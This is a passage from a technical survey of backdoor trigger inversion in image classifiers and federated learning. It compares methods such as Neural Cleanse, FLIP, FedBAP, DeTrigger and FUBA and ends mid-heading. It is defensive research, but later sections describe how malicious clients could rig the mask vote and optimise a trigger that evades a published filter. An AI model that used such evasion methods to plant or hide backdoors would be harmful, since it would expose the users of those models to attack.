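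*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents BTI-DBF, which starts by identifying the features that clean images use, because defenders have clean images but know nothing about the trigger. It learns a mask over the network's internal features such that the model classifies clean images correctly from the selected features and wrongly from the rest. It then trains a second network to make edits of limited size that keep the selected features the same and change the others as much as possible. The class that the model assigns to the edited images is the suspected target, so the defender doesn't have to search class by class. The second network edits each image differently, which makes it harder to distribute and inspect than a single mask and pattern.

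The same researchers compared several estimators on CIFAR-10, using ten backdoored models for each attack and five runs per model. The table gives the share of runs in which each estimator identified the correct target class. Feature distance measures how far the network's internal representations of images with the estimated trigger are from those of images with the real one. Lower is better, but distances can only be compared within a column.

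| Estimator | Patch: target class found | Patch: feature distance | Warping: target class found | Warping: feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (2019) | 100% | 8.20 | 16% | 0.41 |
| Pixel (2022) | 100% | 71.12 | 16% | 0.36 |
| FeatureRE (2022) | 82% | 22.52 | 18% | 0.85 |
| UNICORN (2023) | 100% | 18.34 | 86% | 0.50 |
| BTI-DBF (2024) | 100% | 7.81 | 100% | 0.15 |

For patches, Neural Cleanse, the oldest method, comes close to BTI-DBF, the newest. Pixel's distance is almost nine times that of Neural Cleanse, so a search that finds smaller triggers doesn't necessarily find more faithful ones. The large gains are on warping, where random guessing would find the right class 10% of the time, and in speed. BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds, less than a third of Pixel's time and under a twentieth of UNICORN's.

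The low scores for rival methods should be read with some caution, because Xu, Huang and colleagues tested those methods while proposing their own. Tao and colleagues had used Pixel to detect the same kind of warping attack in published models for four datasets, including CIFAR-10. The two groups used different sets of attacked models, which may explain some of the gap. These results give little reason to abandon the original objective when defending against patches, the standard case in federated experiments.

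### Small triggers in clean models

A small change can also move images from one class to another in a clean model. If one person in a set of face photographs always wears the same unusual glasses, the model may learn to recognise the glasses and label anyone wearing them as that person. Tao and colleagues searched a clean ImageNet model for a small change that would make it classify sea turtles as snowbirds. They found one that altered 432 pixels, under 1% of the image, and worked on 72% of turtle pictures not used in the search. The white squares in the Neural Cleanse experiments covered about the same share of the image. However, the turtle trigger had to work on only one class, whereas the standard search looks for a trigger that works on all classes.

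A class with strong natural features can therefore raise a false alarm. It can also hide a real backdoor, because the outlier test depends on the clean classes having similar mask sizes. Suppose the target class still has a mask of 20, but the other nine have masks of 25, 40, 55, 70, 85, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is now 77.5 and the median absolute deviation is 25, so the target class scores only 1.6 and the test classifies it as clean.

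*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) also reports natural triggers as small as planted ones. Its method, K-Arm, tracks how the mask size changes during the search, because a clean class's mask may start small but doesn't shrink much further. Another method, Ex-Ray, checks whether the estimated trigger relies on the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes, and treats the trigger as natural if the overlap is substantial. Reese and colleagues report that adding Ex-Ray raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

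*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) instead changes the search. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which scores an input y for class k as w(k) · y, where w(k) is a list of weights. Under the paper's assumptions, the weights for a clean class are a weighted sum of its training examples. If the search may use only inputs at right angles to all those examples, the score for that class is always zero. The target class's weights also contain a contribution from triggered images of other classes. Part of that contribution remains under this restriction, so only the target class can get a positive score.

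Deep networks aren't linear, so the restriction becomes a penalty. The defender uses clean examples of class t to find the internal features typical of that class, then adds a third term to the Neural Cleanse objective that grows as the features of triggered images become more similar to them. A clean class then needs a larger mask, because the search is penalized for making images look like that class. For a backdoored class, the search can still use the trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the idea to language models. One of its searches builds the trigger one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps only the best candidates at each length.

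A defender who finds a trigger that nobody planted has raised a false alarm but has still found a real weakness. Attackers can exploit a natural trigger as they would a planted one, as the BackFed benchmark did with tuned triggers. Finding a trigger therefore does not show whether any client was malicious.

### The cost of many classes and the need for clean images

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. For a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on a single graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total, and their largest models could take up to 17 days. Finding a backdoor that works only on images from one particular class requires a search for every pair of source and target classes. For the same face model, that would be about 1.6 million searches, which would take about 278 days at the same speed.

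Most of these searches can stop early. The ranking of classes by mask size settles after about ten iterations, so Wang and colleagues finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes, plus 100 random ones to measure normal mask size. They cut the time to 1.3 hours and still found the target class, with nine false alarms. K-Arm repeatedly switches to whichever class looks most promising, with some randomness so that it doesn't drop the right one too soon. Reese and colleagues report that this takes 62% to 99% less time than searching every class in full.

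The need for clean images is harder to avoid, because the loss measures how the trigger changes the model's predictions on them. With too few images, the search can find a pattern that works only on those images. Tao and colleagues used 50 ImageNet images per search and required a 90% success rate on them. On new images, the triggers found by Neural Cleanse succeeded 42% of the time on average, and those found by Pixel succeeded 62% of the time.

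Methods differ in how many images they need. UNICORN used ten labelled images per class, while Xu, Huang and colleagues gave every method 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender usually needs labels to leave out images that already belong to class t or to learn which features are normal for a class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's task, but it is built for one family of models that match images with text. In federated learning, suitable images stay on the clients' devices, so the server must either run the trigger search with the clients' help or find a substitute for real data.

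## Estimating a trigger when client data cannot be pooled

Asking clients to run the trigger search doesn't fully solve the shortage of images, because a single client's data may cover only a few classes. A client whose photographs nearly all show dogs can search for a patch that makes the model classify dogs as birds, but can't check whether the same patch works on trucks. The search may find a patch that exploits a natural weakness in how the model separates those two classes, and miss the backdoor.

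Researchers usually simulate uneven client data by randomly dividing each class among the clients, with shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter α make the shares more unequal. If 100 clients share CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with α = 0.5, a common setting, a client has 50 images per class on average, but five or fewer for about a quarter of the classes.

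### Generating images on the server

*FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) needs no real images and instead compares the global model before and after each round. It relies on two properties of triggers: a model learns them faster than ordinary features, and they affect its classifications more strongly.

The server averages all the updates into a provisional global model. It then trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a class label into an image. The training favours images that the provisional model confidently assigns to the requested class, but for which the old global model gives every class a similar probability. These images reflect what the model learned during the round, including both ordinary knowledge and any trigger.

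A second generator isolates patterns that override other images. For each class c, the server adds the generated pattern to the first-stage images of all the other classes and subtracts it from the first-stage image of class c. In the version of the method that first appeared in 2023, the generator minimises the sum over all classes of

γS + λ(1 − P) + (1 − γ − λ)Q

S is the standard deviation of the old model's class probabilities, averaged over the altered images. With ten classes, it is 0 if every class gets 10% and 0.3 if one class gets 100%. P is the provisional model's average probability for class c on the other classes' images after the addition, and Q is its probability for class c on that class's own image after the subtraction. The constants γ and λ set the weight of each term. An ordinary feature, such as a dog's ear, may help the model recognise a dog, but adding one to a truck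 rarely makes the model classify the truck as a dog. A trigger makes the model misclassify trucks too, so it gets a lower loss.

Finally, the server runs each client's model on the generated trigger images. It discards any model that assigns one of them to the intended class with more than 50% confidence, then averages the rest into the new global model.

In the 2023 tests, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, and each round used ten clients. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, the method lowered the attack success rate from 92.8% to 2.5%. Clean accuracy was 85.5%, the same as in a run without attackers. Yang and colleagues also report that the method works when 80% of clients are malicious, though they tested this only on handwritten digits, an easy dataset. The filter doesn't need an honest majority because it assesses each model by its response to a pattern, not by its similarity to other models.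 In the 80% test, the attack success rate was 0.9%, compared with at least 99.8% for Krum, FLAME and the other filters tested. Clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 93.8% because few honest clients were left to train the model.

Uneven data made the method harder to tune. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 and a confidence threshold of 0.5, the attack success rate was 7.4%, close to the 6.5% for triggered images on a model that had not been attacked. Raising the threshold to 0.6 increased the rate to 45.5%, while lowering it to 0.3 cut clean accuracy by about ten points. With even data, all three thresholds worked about equally well. The second generator also mattered much more when data was uneven. Without it, the attack success rate on traffic signs was 0.1% with even data but 89.7% with α = 0.1, because the remaining images mixed trigger knowledge with ordinary knowledge of the classes.

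The method needs a clean earlier model. If the old global model already responds to the trigger, it no longer gives every class a similar probability on triggered images, so the S term steers the generator away from the trigger. One missed backdoor could therefore make the same trigger harder to find in later rounds. A defender who starts after training may have only the finished model, or a set of saved models without knowing which are clean.

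### Searching on the clients' devices

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) lets each honest client search for triggers on its own, using its own real images. The client looks for small triggers that work on the current global model, without trying to decide whether the model has a backdoor. It adds these triggers to its images and trains on the altered images with their correct labels, alongside the originals. The update it sends therefore weakens the link between such patterns and their target classes.

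With ten classes there are 90 pairs of source and target class, too many to search in full every round. The client starts with ten searches, one per target class, and uses the changes in loss to estimate how large a trigger each pair needs. It then focuses on the pairs that seem to need the largest triggers, because Zhang and colleagues expect training to make the most difference there. If the client has more than five images of each class in a pair, it searches in both directions. If only one class has enough images, it searches from that class to the other.

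Training against estimated triggers tends to lower the model's confidence on triggered inputs, so at inference FLIP also rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold (0.3 for the two simpler datasets and 0.4 for CIFAR-10). Zhang and colleagues tested both the training and the rejection step against an attack in which four of the ten clients in every round were malicious. The table gives attack success rates.

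| Dataset | No defence | Threshold only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100.0% | 51.8% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 83.1% | 52.5% | 22.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked more than half the time with training alone. Much of the remaining protection comes from rejecting inputs, which leaves the user with no prediction for them. Using training and rejection together lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points on digits, 7.4 on clothing and 6.6 on CIFAR-10.

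A more accurate estimate of the trigger would have improved both security and clean accuracy. In an easier CIFAR-10 test, where each malicious client took part in only one round, training against random coloured patches left the attack success rate at 81.0%, about the same as with no defence. Training against the estimated triggers lowered the success rate to 7.8%, with clean accuracy of 73.4%. Training against the attacker's real trigger lowered the success rate to 2.6% and kept clean accuracy at 77.0%, close to the undefended model's 77.5%.

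Uneven data did little to weaken FLIP in the one test that varied the unevenness. On handwritten digits, again with malicious clients taking part only once, FLIP kept the attack success rate below 2% for every α from 0.2 to 2.0. This is weak evidence that it would do as well on harder images or against a persistent attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about FLIP, runs the same search and trains the resulting triggers into the model as extra backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 14.0% and clean accuracy fell to 60.1%, 11 points lower than under the ordinary attack. They count this as a failed attack, although the loss of accuracy might be enough for an attacker who only wants to damage the model.

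### What the FLIP theorem proves

FLIP includes a proof that training against an estimated trigger helps if the estimate is close enough to the real one. The proof covers one round with one honest and one malicious client, and a model with a single layer of weights. It treats the trigger as a fixed pattern δ added to every input, and the honest client's estimate as δ + ε, where ε is the error. A patch that replaces pixels is equivalent to adding a fixed pattern only if the pixels underneath are the same in every image, like the black corners of digit images.

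Let ΔW be the global weights with the defence minus the weights without it. For an input x, the list xΔW shows how much the defence changes the score of each class. Theorem 1 states that, if y is the input's label, the change in loss lies between

min over t of (xΔW)ₜ − (xΔW)ᵧ  and  max over t of (xΔW)ₜ − (xΔW)ᵧ

For a triggered input, y is the target class, so a higher loss means a weaker attack. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the defence changes the scores for cat, dog and bird by 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3. The loss then rises by between 0 and 0.7.

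Under Theorem 2, if no entry of the error ε exceeds a given limit, the lower bound summed over all triggered inputs is at least zero. But the lower bound cannot exceed zero for any input, because the smallest change among all the classes can't be larger than the target class's own change. The condition therefore holds only if, on every triggered input, no class's score changes less favourably than the target's. In that case the attack can't become easier and will normally become harder, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much, or that any single prediction will change. For clean inputs, it gives an upper bound on the rise in loss but doesn't show that this bound is low.

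An honest client can't check the condition because it doesn't know δ. The proof also assumes that the malicious client sends the same update whether or not the honest client uses the defence, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem's setting on handwritten digits with a malicious client that attacked repeatedly, and the attack success rate fell from 63.8% to 4.9%. The theorem helps explain why the method can work, and experiments support that explanation, but it doesn't certify any particular model.

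### Combining the clients' masks

In FLIP, each client relies on its own search, even if it has few classes. FedBAP combines the clients' results. At round 100 of the 200 training rounds in Yan and colleagues' tests, every client runs the standard search for each target class, using its own images and the current global model. The client keeps the smallest mask that works at least 90% of the time. The server averages the masks from all the clients, then sets each pixel to 1 if its average is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.

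The clients share only the location of the trigger. Each client designs its own pattern to fill that location, choosing one that changes the network's internal representation of its images as much as possible, and then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. The location seems to matter more than the pattern, since replacing these patterns with random ones raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 1.55% to 2.25%. Removing a further mechanism, which strengthens this training when its effect fades, raised the rate to 97.3%.

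FedBAP did better than FLIP in Yan and colleagues' tests, most clearly against A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger to survive attempts to remove it. With uneven CIFAR-10 data, A3FL succeeded 100% of the time against FLIP and 2.4% against FedBAP. For a fixed patch, the rates were 4.4% and 1.6%. FedBAP's clean accuracy was about 90%, compared with 86% under plain averaging. Part of that gain may come from extra training, since FedBAP clients make ten passes through their data per round on top of the usual two.

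The way the server combines the masks gives attackers a new target. If every mask contains only zeros and ones, a pixel's average is the share of clients that marked it, so the 0.5 cut-off is a majority vote on each pixel, and a tie keeps the pixel. Malicious clients also vote, and they can leave out the pixels of the real trigger or mark harmless pixels so that honest clients train against the wrong part of the image. The table shows how many honest votes decide the result among 100 clients if all the malicious ones vote the same way.

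| Malicious clients | Honest votes needed to keep a pixel the attackers leave out | Honest votes needed to add a pixel the attackers mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| 10 | 50 of 90 (56%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| 20 | 50 of 80 (63%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |
| 40 | 50 of 60 (83%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| 50 | 50 of 50 (100%) | None |

Uneven data makes these thresholds harder to meet, because clients whose data covers only a few classes may find natural triggers in different places. If only 70% of honest clients find the real patch, 20 malicious clients can't remove it, but 40 can.

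Before the cut-off, mask values can range from 0 to 1, which gives malicious clients a little more power. If 80 honest clients each give a pixel 0.4 and 20 malicious ones give it 1, the average is 0.52 and the server keeps the pixel. The server must also enforce the range, or one client could send a value of 50 and single-handedly determine whether the pixel is kept.

When Yan and colleagues made as many as 40% of clients malicious, the attack success rate stayed below 3% for the fixed patch and below 6% for two stronger attacks. These attacks tamper with training data, weights or triggers but not with the masks, so the results don't show how well the vote resists manipulation.

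### Reading the trigger from gradients

A server with a few clean images could run an ordinary trigger search on every client's model, but this would take too long. With ten models and ten classes, each round would need 100 searches, which would add 24 minutes at Neural Cleanse's speed on the large face-recognition model.

*DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the long search with a few gradient calculations. The server needs between 10 and 1,000 clean images that cover every class. For each client's model and each possible target class, it calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the prediction. It keeps only the changes that push predictions towards the target class and averages them over the images, because some gradients reflect a particular image's content, while the trigger should appear in the same place every time. It rescales the result to run from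 0 to 1 and uses the pixels above 0.5 as a mask. It then puts the estimated pattern into the images and repeats the calculation to sharpen it.

The server also divides the model's class scores by 5 before converting them to probabilities. If two classes score 10 and 0, this lowers the first class's probability from almost 100% to 88%. Lee and colleagues found that moderate scaling brought the estimated trigger closer to the real one. They suggest that scaling moves images nearer to the boundary between classes, where the trigger has more influence than the image's own content.

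The server looks for malicious models by calculating each pattern's total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A 4×4 block of ones in the corner of an otherwise empty image has a total variation of 8, while 16 isolated pixels away from the edges have 64. A low total variation suggests a compact patch, so this step may miss triggers spread thinly across the image.

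Uneven client data puts some honest models below the cut-off and some malicious ones above it. The server therefore adds each suspicious pattern to its clean images and clears the model if the predictions don't change. It then tests the remaining models with the confirmed triggers to catch any malicious ones it missed.

When DeTrigger finds a malicious model, it sets to zero the weights that respond most strongly to the estimated trigger, then includes the model in the average rather than discarding it. Lee and colleagues explain why with an experiment in which only the five malicious clients had pictures of the digits 7, 8 and 9. When the server was given the identities of these clients and excluded them, the attack success rate fell from 50.3% to 2.0%, but accuracy on those three digits also fell, from 90.1% to 37.5%.

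Lee and colleagues report detection up to 251 times faster than earlier methods and a reduction in backdoor attacks of up to 98.9%, with little loss of clean accuracy. Their standard test had 25 malicious clients among 100, and they assume fewer than half of clients are malicious.

### Estimating and using the trigger at different times

FilterFL, FLIP, FedBAP and DeTrigger use their estimates mainly during training, to reject, retrain or prune models, but trigger estimation doesn't require this. Luo and Chow (2024), in *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*, estimate triggers during training but save them for use afterwards. Their system, Sanitizer, is for federated projects in which clients plant backdoors on purpose, as watermarks that prove they contributed. The server can't tell these from malicious backdoors, so it disables all of them on natural images.

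Sanitizer searches for a trigger in each client's network throughout training. In each round, the server extracts the fifth of the client's network that seems most involved in the backdoor and continues that client's search from the previous round's mask and pattern. The server uses clean images equal to 5% of the dataset, which Luo and Chow keep separate from the clients' data. After training, the server adds the estimated triggers to clean images and retrains the finished model to classify those images correctly.

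Luo and Chow tested Sanitizer with 20 clients, half of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 97.0% to 12.2%, near the 10% expected from random guessing. The drop isn't due to retraining alone, because Sanitizer also prunes suspicious parts of every client's model in each round.

| Method | Images for the search | When it estimates the trigger | When it uses the estimate | Who must be honest |
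|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilterFL | Generated by the server | Every round | Same round | Server, and enough clients to train the model; the previous global model must be clean |
| FLIP | Each client's own | Every round | Same round; rejects inputs at inference | Enough clients to outweigh the attackers (six of ten in the main tests) |
| FedBAP | Each client's own | Once, halfway through training | Every later round | Server, and enough clients to win the mask vote |
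| DeTrigger | 10 to 1,000 clean images on the server | Every round | Same round | Server and more than half of clients |
| Sanitizer | Clean images on the server, 5% of the dataset | Gradually, over all rounds | After training | Server (half of clients were honest in the tests) |

FilterFL, DeTrigger and Sanitizer need access to each client's model, so they conflict with ordinary secure aggregation. In FLIP and FedBAP, the server only has to average what clients send, and the trigger searches run on the global model. FedBAP's mask search runs only once, so clients could just as well run it on the finished model. A defender can then wait until training is over to estimate the trigger and use it, as FUBA does by giving the estimated trigger to end-users.

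## Applying the estimated trigger at inference

*FUBA*, short for "Federated Uncovering of Backdoor Attacks" (Espinoza Castellon, Singh and colleagues, 2023), describes a defense that runs after training. The server estimates the attacker's trigger from the finished global model and sends it to end-users, who use it on their own data. The researchers claim that this works with uneven client data, needs no shared dataset and doesn't depend on how many clients are malicious. The paper's abstract gives this outline and these claims, but not the search algorithm, the exact step that end-users run or the error rates.

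The claim about uneven data is plausible, because a server that never compares clients can't mistake an honest client with unusual photographs for an attacker. The claim about datasets is harder to assess, because a trigger search normally measures its loss on clean images. A server without clean images could generate them, as FilterFL does, or have clients run the search on their own. If clients ran the search, malicious ones would help produce the estimate, and their number would matter again, as it does in Yan and colleagues' mask vote.

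The same four researchers presented a French conference paper three months before *FUBA*. Its title, as given in Espinoza Castellon's list of publications, mentions both pattern estimation and pruning, which removes the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. Unlike a pruned model, which protects anyone who runs it, an estimated pattern protects only the people who check their inputs against it. Other researchers have developed several ways to make that check, mostly for models trained in one place.

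### Comparing neuron activity

Wang and colleagues' filter in Neural Cleanse compares neuron activity, because an end-user who searched each input's pixels for the estimated trigger would miss the attacker's patch if the two differed. They had seen such differences in their experiments.

The defender first adds the estimated trigger to clean images and finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity rises most. For each new input, the filter averages the activity of those neurons and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using clean inputs. For a 5% false-alarm rate, it is the level that 5% of those inputs exceed. After an alarm, the system can reject the input or give it a "safe" label chosen in advance.

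The neurons most involved in the backdoor are much more active on triggered images than on clean ones. In the traffic-sign model, their average activity was 43 on clean images, 270 on images with the estimated trigger and 304 on images with the attacker's trigger. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the four models with white-square triggers. It missed less than 0.01% when the attacker used randomly coloured pixels instead of a white square.

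The filter worked less well on the two Trojan Attack models. It missed 4.3% of triggered images in one and 28.5% in the other, and far more at stricter thresholds. In both models, the estimated trigger activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor only about half as strongly as the attacker's trigger did, which Wang and colleagues suggest explains the weaker results.

### Inferring the true class

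An end-user who receives only an alarm knows that a picture labelled "truck" may show something else, but not what. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues propose a detector that also infers the true class. It requires the model, the target class t, the estimated pattern and a few clean images of every class.

The defender prepares it once:

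1. Add the estimated pattern to the clean images of every class except t.
2. Run these images, along with unaltered images of class t, through the network and record the activity of a deep layer.
3. For each class, fit a probability model to the recorded activity, normalised first. This gives one model for clean images of t and one for triggered images of each other class.

At inference, the detector ignores any input that the network doesn't assign to t. For the rest, it calculates how likely the observed activity is under each probability model and picks the class with the highest likelihood, so the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold. Suppose t is the truck class, the network labels a picture a truck, and the log-likelihoods are −30 for clean trucks, −12 for triggered cats and −15 for triggered dogs. The detector classifies the picture as a cat with the trigger added. If clean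 trucks had scored highest, it would have kept the network's label.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues gave the defender 100 clean images per class and tested a faint chessboard over the whole image, a single altered pixel and a 3×3 white box as triggers. For each trigger, they built one attack on a single source class and another on all source classes. They report no false alarms in these attacks and describe the detection rates as relatively high. The detector inferred the true class less accurately than Neural Cleanse did at its best, but Neural Cleanse's best results depended on a well-chosen threshold. Results were similar on digits, clothing and faces, including faces with the two Trojan Attack triggers.

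Finding zero false alarms is stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate when more clean images are tested. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so setting aside 100 leaves 900 of the target class. If none of those 900 raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%.

The need for clean images of every class is hard to meet in a federated setting. An end-user whose photographs nearly all show dogs can't fit a probability model for ship images containing the trigger. The server could fit the probability model and send it to end-users, but only if it had the images. With Neural Cleanse's filter, the end-user needs only some ordinary inputs to set the threshold.

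### Covering the trigger or subtracting it

The end-user can also remove the suspected trigger and run the model again. If the mask is 1 on a patch and 0 elsewhere, the trigger has completely replaced the original pixels there, so the end-user fills the patch with a neutral value, such as the average colour of the surrounding pixels. If the model's answer then changes from "bird" to "cat", the picture probably carried the trigger, and "cat" is the natural guess at its true class. If the answer is still "bird", the end-user keeps it.

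Where the mask lies between 0 and 1, some of the original image survives, and the end-user can recover it by solving the trigger formula for x:

x = (x' − m ⊙ p) / (1−m)

The division is pixel by pixel. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.5 and the trigger has a pattern value of 1.0 and a mask value of 0.2 there, adding the trigger raises the brightness to 0.6. Subtracting the trigger's contribution of 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 restores the original brightness, (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

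At a mask value of m, an error in the estimated pattern shifts the recovered pixel by m/(1−m) times that error. With a mask value of 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the pattern shifts the pixel by 0.025. With a mask value of 0.9, the same error shifts it by 0.9, nearly the full range from black to white, so covering the pixel is safer. Subtraction also distorts clean images. A clean pixel of 0.5 would become 0.375, which is one reason to reserve the step for inputs the model assigns to the target class.

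Covering requires only the mask and a second prediction. The end-user needs no clean images and no access to the network's internal activity, so covering could be used even on a model that somebody else hosts. The Neural Cleanse experiments did not test it. An end-user with some labelled images can measure its effect on clean inputs by covering the masked area and counting how many predictions change. This does not show whether covering stops the backdoor, which depends on whether the estimated mask lies over the real patch.

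### A corrected network as a second opinion

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) leave the image unchanged and correct the network's response to it. They observe that a trigger shifts neuron activity in a similar direction for every image that carries it, so reversing the shift should let the network recognise what is really in the picture.

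The defender measures each neuron's activity on clean images, then on the same images with the estimated trigger added. A correction after each neuron turns its activity z into (z − μ)/σ and clips values outside a lower and an upper limit. The defender leaves the trained weights unchanged and adjusts μ, σ and the limits until the corrected activity on triggered images has nearly the same distribution as the original activity on clean ones.

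For example, suppose a neuron averages 2 on clean images with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 on triggered images with a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting μ = 4 and σ = 0.5 turns 5 into 2 and 5.5 into 3, which restores the clean average and standard deviation.

Without a limit, that correction would turn a clean value of 2 into −4, so the corrected network isn't a good replacement for the original. Li and colleagues use it only to check inputs that the original network assigns to a class the defender has identified as a target. For all other inputs, the system keeps the original network's answer. It also keeps that answer if the corrected network agrees with it. If the two networks disagree, the system reports a trigger and gives the corrected network's answer.

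With ten equally common classes and one target, about a tenth of clean inputs need the second run, so the average computation per prediction rises by roughly 10%. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, it rises by about 2%. Covering the trigger adds about the same amount of computation if the end-user follows the same rule.

Li and colleagues gave the defender 1,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, too few to retrain the network well. Methods that did retrain it mostly disabled the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 3% to 20%, even with settings chosen to favor them. Li and colleagues report that their own method generally did better, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. They insist that the defender first check whether the model has a backdoor, because correcting a clean model wastes computation and can only introduce errors.

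### How many alarms are real

Wang and colleagues tested their filter on equal numbers of clean and triggered images. An end-user will see a far smaller proportion of triggered images, and most end-users may never see one.

Suppose one input in 1,000 carries the trigger, and a filter flags 95% of triggered inputs and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 triggered ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of the 5,090 flagged inputs would carry the trigger. In a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, 95% of the flagged images would carry it.

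Testing only the inputs that the model assigns to the target class helps a lot. The next table assumes ten equally common classes and a backdoor that always works.

| Inputs tested | False-alarm rate | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Target class only | 5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Target class only | 0.5% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

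The second row may be optimistic for a filter based on neuron activity. Neurons that push the network towards "bird" when the trigger is present may also be active on real birds, so false alarms could be concentrated in the class under test. An end-user should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on clean images of the target class.

A service that receives inputs from many people can also combine alarms from the same sender. If one sender in 1,000 is an attacker who always adds the trigger, each alarm from the original filter multiplies the odds that a sender is an attacker by 95/5, or 19. The probability is about 2% after one alarm and about 87% after alarms on three inputs, provided the false alarms are independent. They won't be if someone sends three similar photographs that all set off the filter. A phone that runs the model privately for its owner can't use this method because it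 has no record of senders.

### Rejecting inputs or correcting them

Rejecting a flagged input leaves the end-user without an answer. In the second row of the table, this happens for 595 of 100,000 inputs, and 500 of those 595 are clean. Whether this is tolerable depends on the fallback. A hospital can pass a rejected scan to a radiologist, but a car must still set its speed after rejecting a road sign.

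Correction has the advantage that the end-user always gets an answer, but every false alarm on a real member of the target class replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one. The density test, the second opinion and covering all raise an alarm when their result is a class other than the target. If "bird" is the target class and the picture really is a bird, any other class is wrong.

If the clean inputs in the table belong to the target class, and correction finds the true class of 90% of the triggered inputs it flags, then at a 5% false-alarm rate it fixes about 86 answers and makes 500 correct ones wrong. Only 14% of corrected answers are then right. At a 0.5% rate, it fixes 86 and makes 50 wrong. Correction fixes more answers than it makes wrong only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.9%, and this limit is lower still if triggers are rarer than one in 1,000.

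Those counts weight all errors equally, but some may matter more than others. An attacker chooses when to use a trigger and what it should achieve, so one successful attack on a face-recognition lock could matter more than hundreds of misclassified bird pictures. A compromise might be to show both answers, or to correct automatically only when the second answer is confident and reject the input otherwise. Neural Cleanse's "safe" label is another option when one answer is clearly the least dangerous, such as refusing entry.

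### Whom the end-user has to trust

Sending out a trigger pattern instead of a repaired model leaves part of the defence to end-users, who may not have taken part in training. They depend on the server to run the search properly and report what it finds. A dishonest server could leave a backdoor unreported, or send a false mask that makes end-users cover useful parts of their images.

End-users can partly check a warning about a trigger themselves. If they are told that a patch makes the model classify every image as a bird, they can add it to 50 of their own pictures and count how many are classified as birds. If 48 are, the patch works, although a natural weakness of the model could produce the same result. If only two are, the warning is probably wrong or the pattern damaged. No such test can show that the server has disclosed every trigger it found.

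The defence also depends on the end-user running it. The backdoor stays in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model but ignores the accompanying pattern has no protection. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time without a defence, and 60% of end-users run one that catches 95% of triggered inputs, the average success rate falls only to 39%. An attacker who can tell which end-users have no defence will still succeed against them 90% of the time. The problem grows if people share the weights without the pattern, because recipients then get the backdoor without the pattern they need to defend against it.

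Defences that act during training don't have this problem, though they require more from clients. In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), for example, clients use adversarial learning (training on inputs designed to fool the model) to counter the backdoor. Any resulting protection is in the model's weights, so end-users get it without doing anything.

### What malicious clients learn

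A malicious client may also be an end-user, and then it receives the estimated trigger along with everyone else. It can no longer change the finished model, but it can change the trigger it uses. Since patches similar to the trigger usually work too, it can search for one that activates the backdoor without setting off the defence. Against Neural Cleanse's filter, it could look for a mask and pattern that minimise

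ℓ(f(x'), t) + β · max(0, a(x') − τ)

Here x' is the triggered image, a(x') is the average activity of the neurons that the filter monitors, τ is the filter's threshold and β sets how heavily the search penalises images that the filter would flag. The second term is zero for any image that passes the filter. This is the defender's search with a different penalty, and the attacker can run it in private. If the defence covers the estimated trigger instead, the attacker could look for a working patch outside the published mask. The attacker may not find a good trigger in either case, but the defence gives it a clear objective and does not limit the number of attempts.

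Secrecy would only slow such an attacker down, because a malicious client has the global model and can run its own trigger search to guess roughly what the server will find. Disclosure mainly saves it from guessing details such as the exact mask or threshold.

An estimated trigger can work as well as the attacker's own, so publishing one lets even recipients who had nothing to do with the attack use the backdoor against anybody who doesn't run the defence. The server could send less, for example only the mask to end-users who just need to cover that part of the input. This would be a small obstacle, because anyone with the model could search for a pattern to fit the mask.

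### Conditions that replace the honest majority

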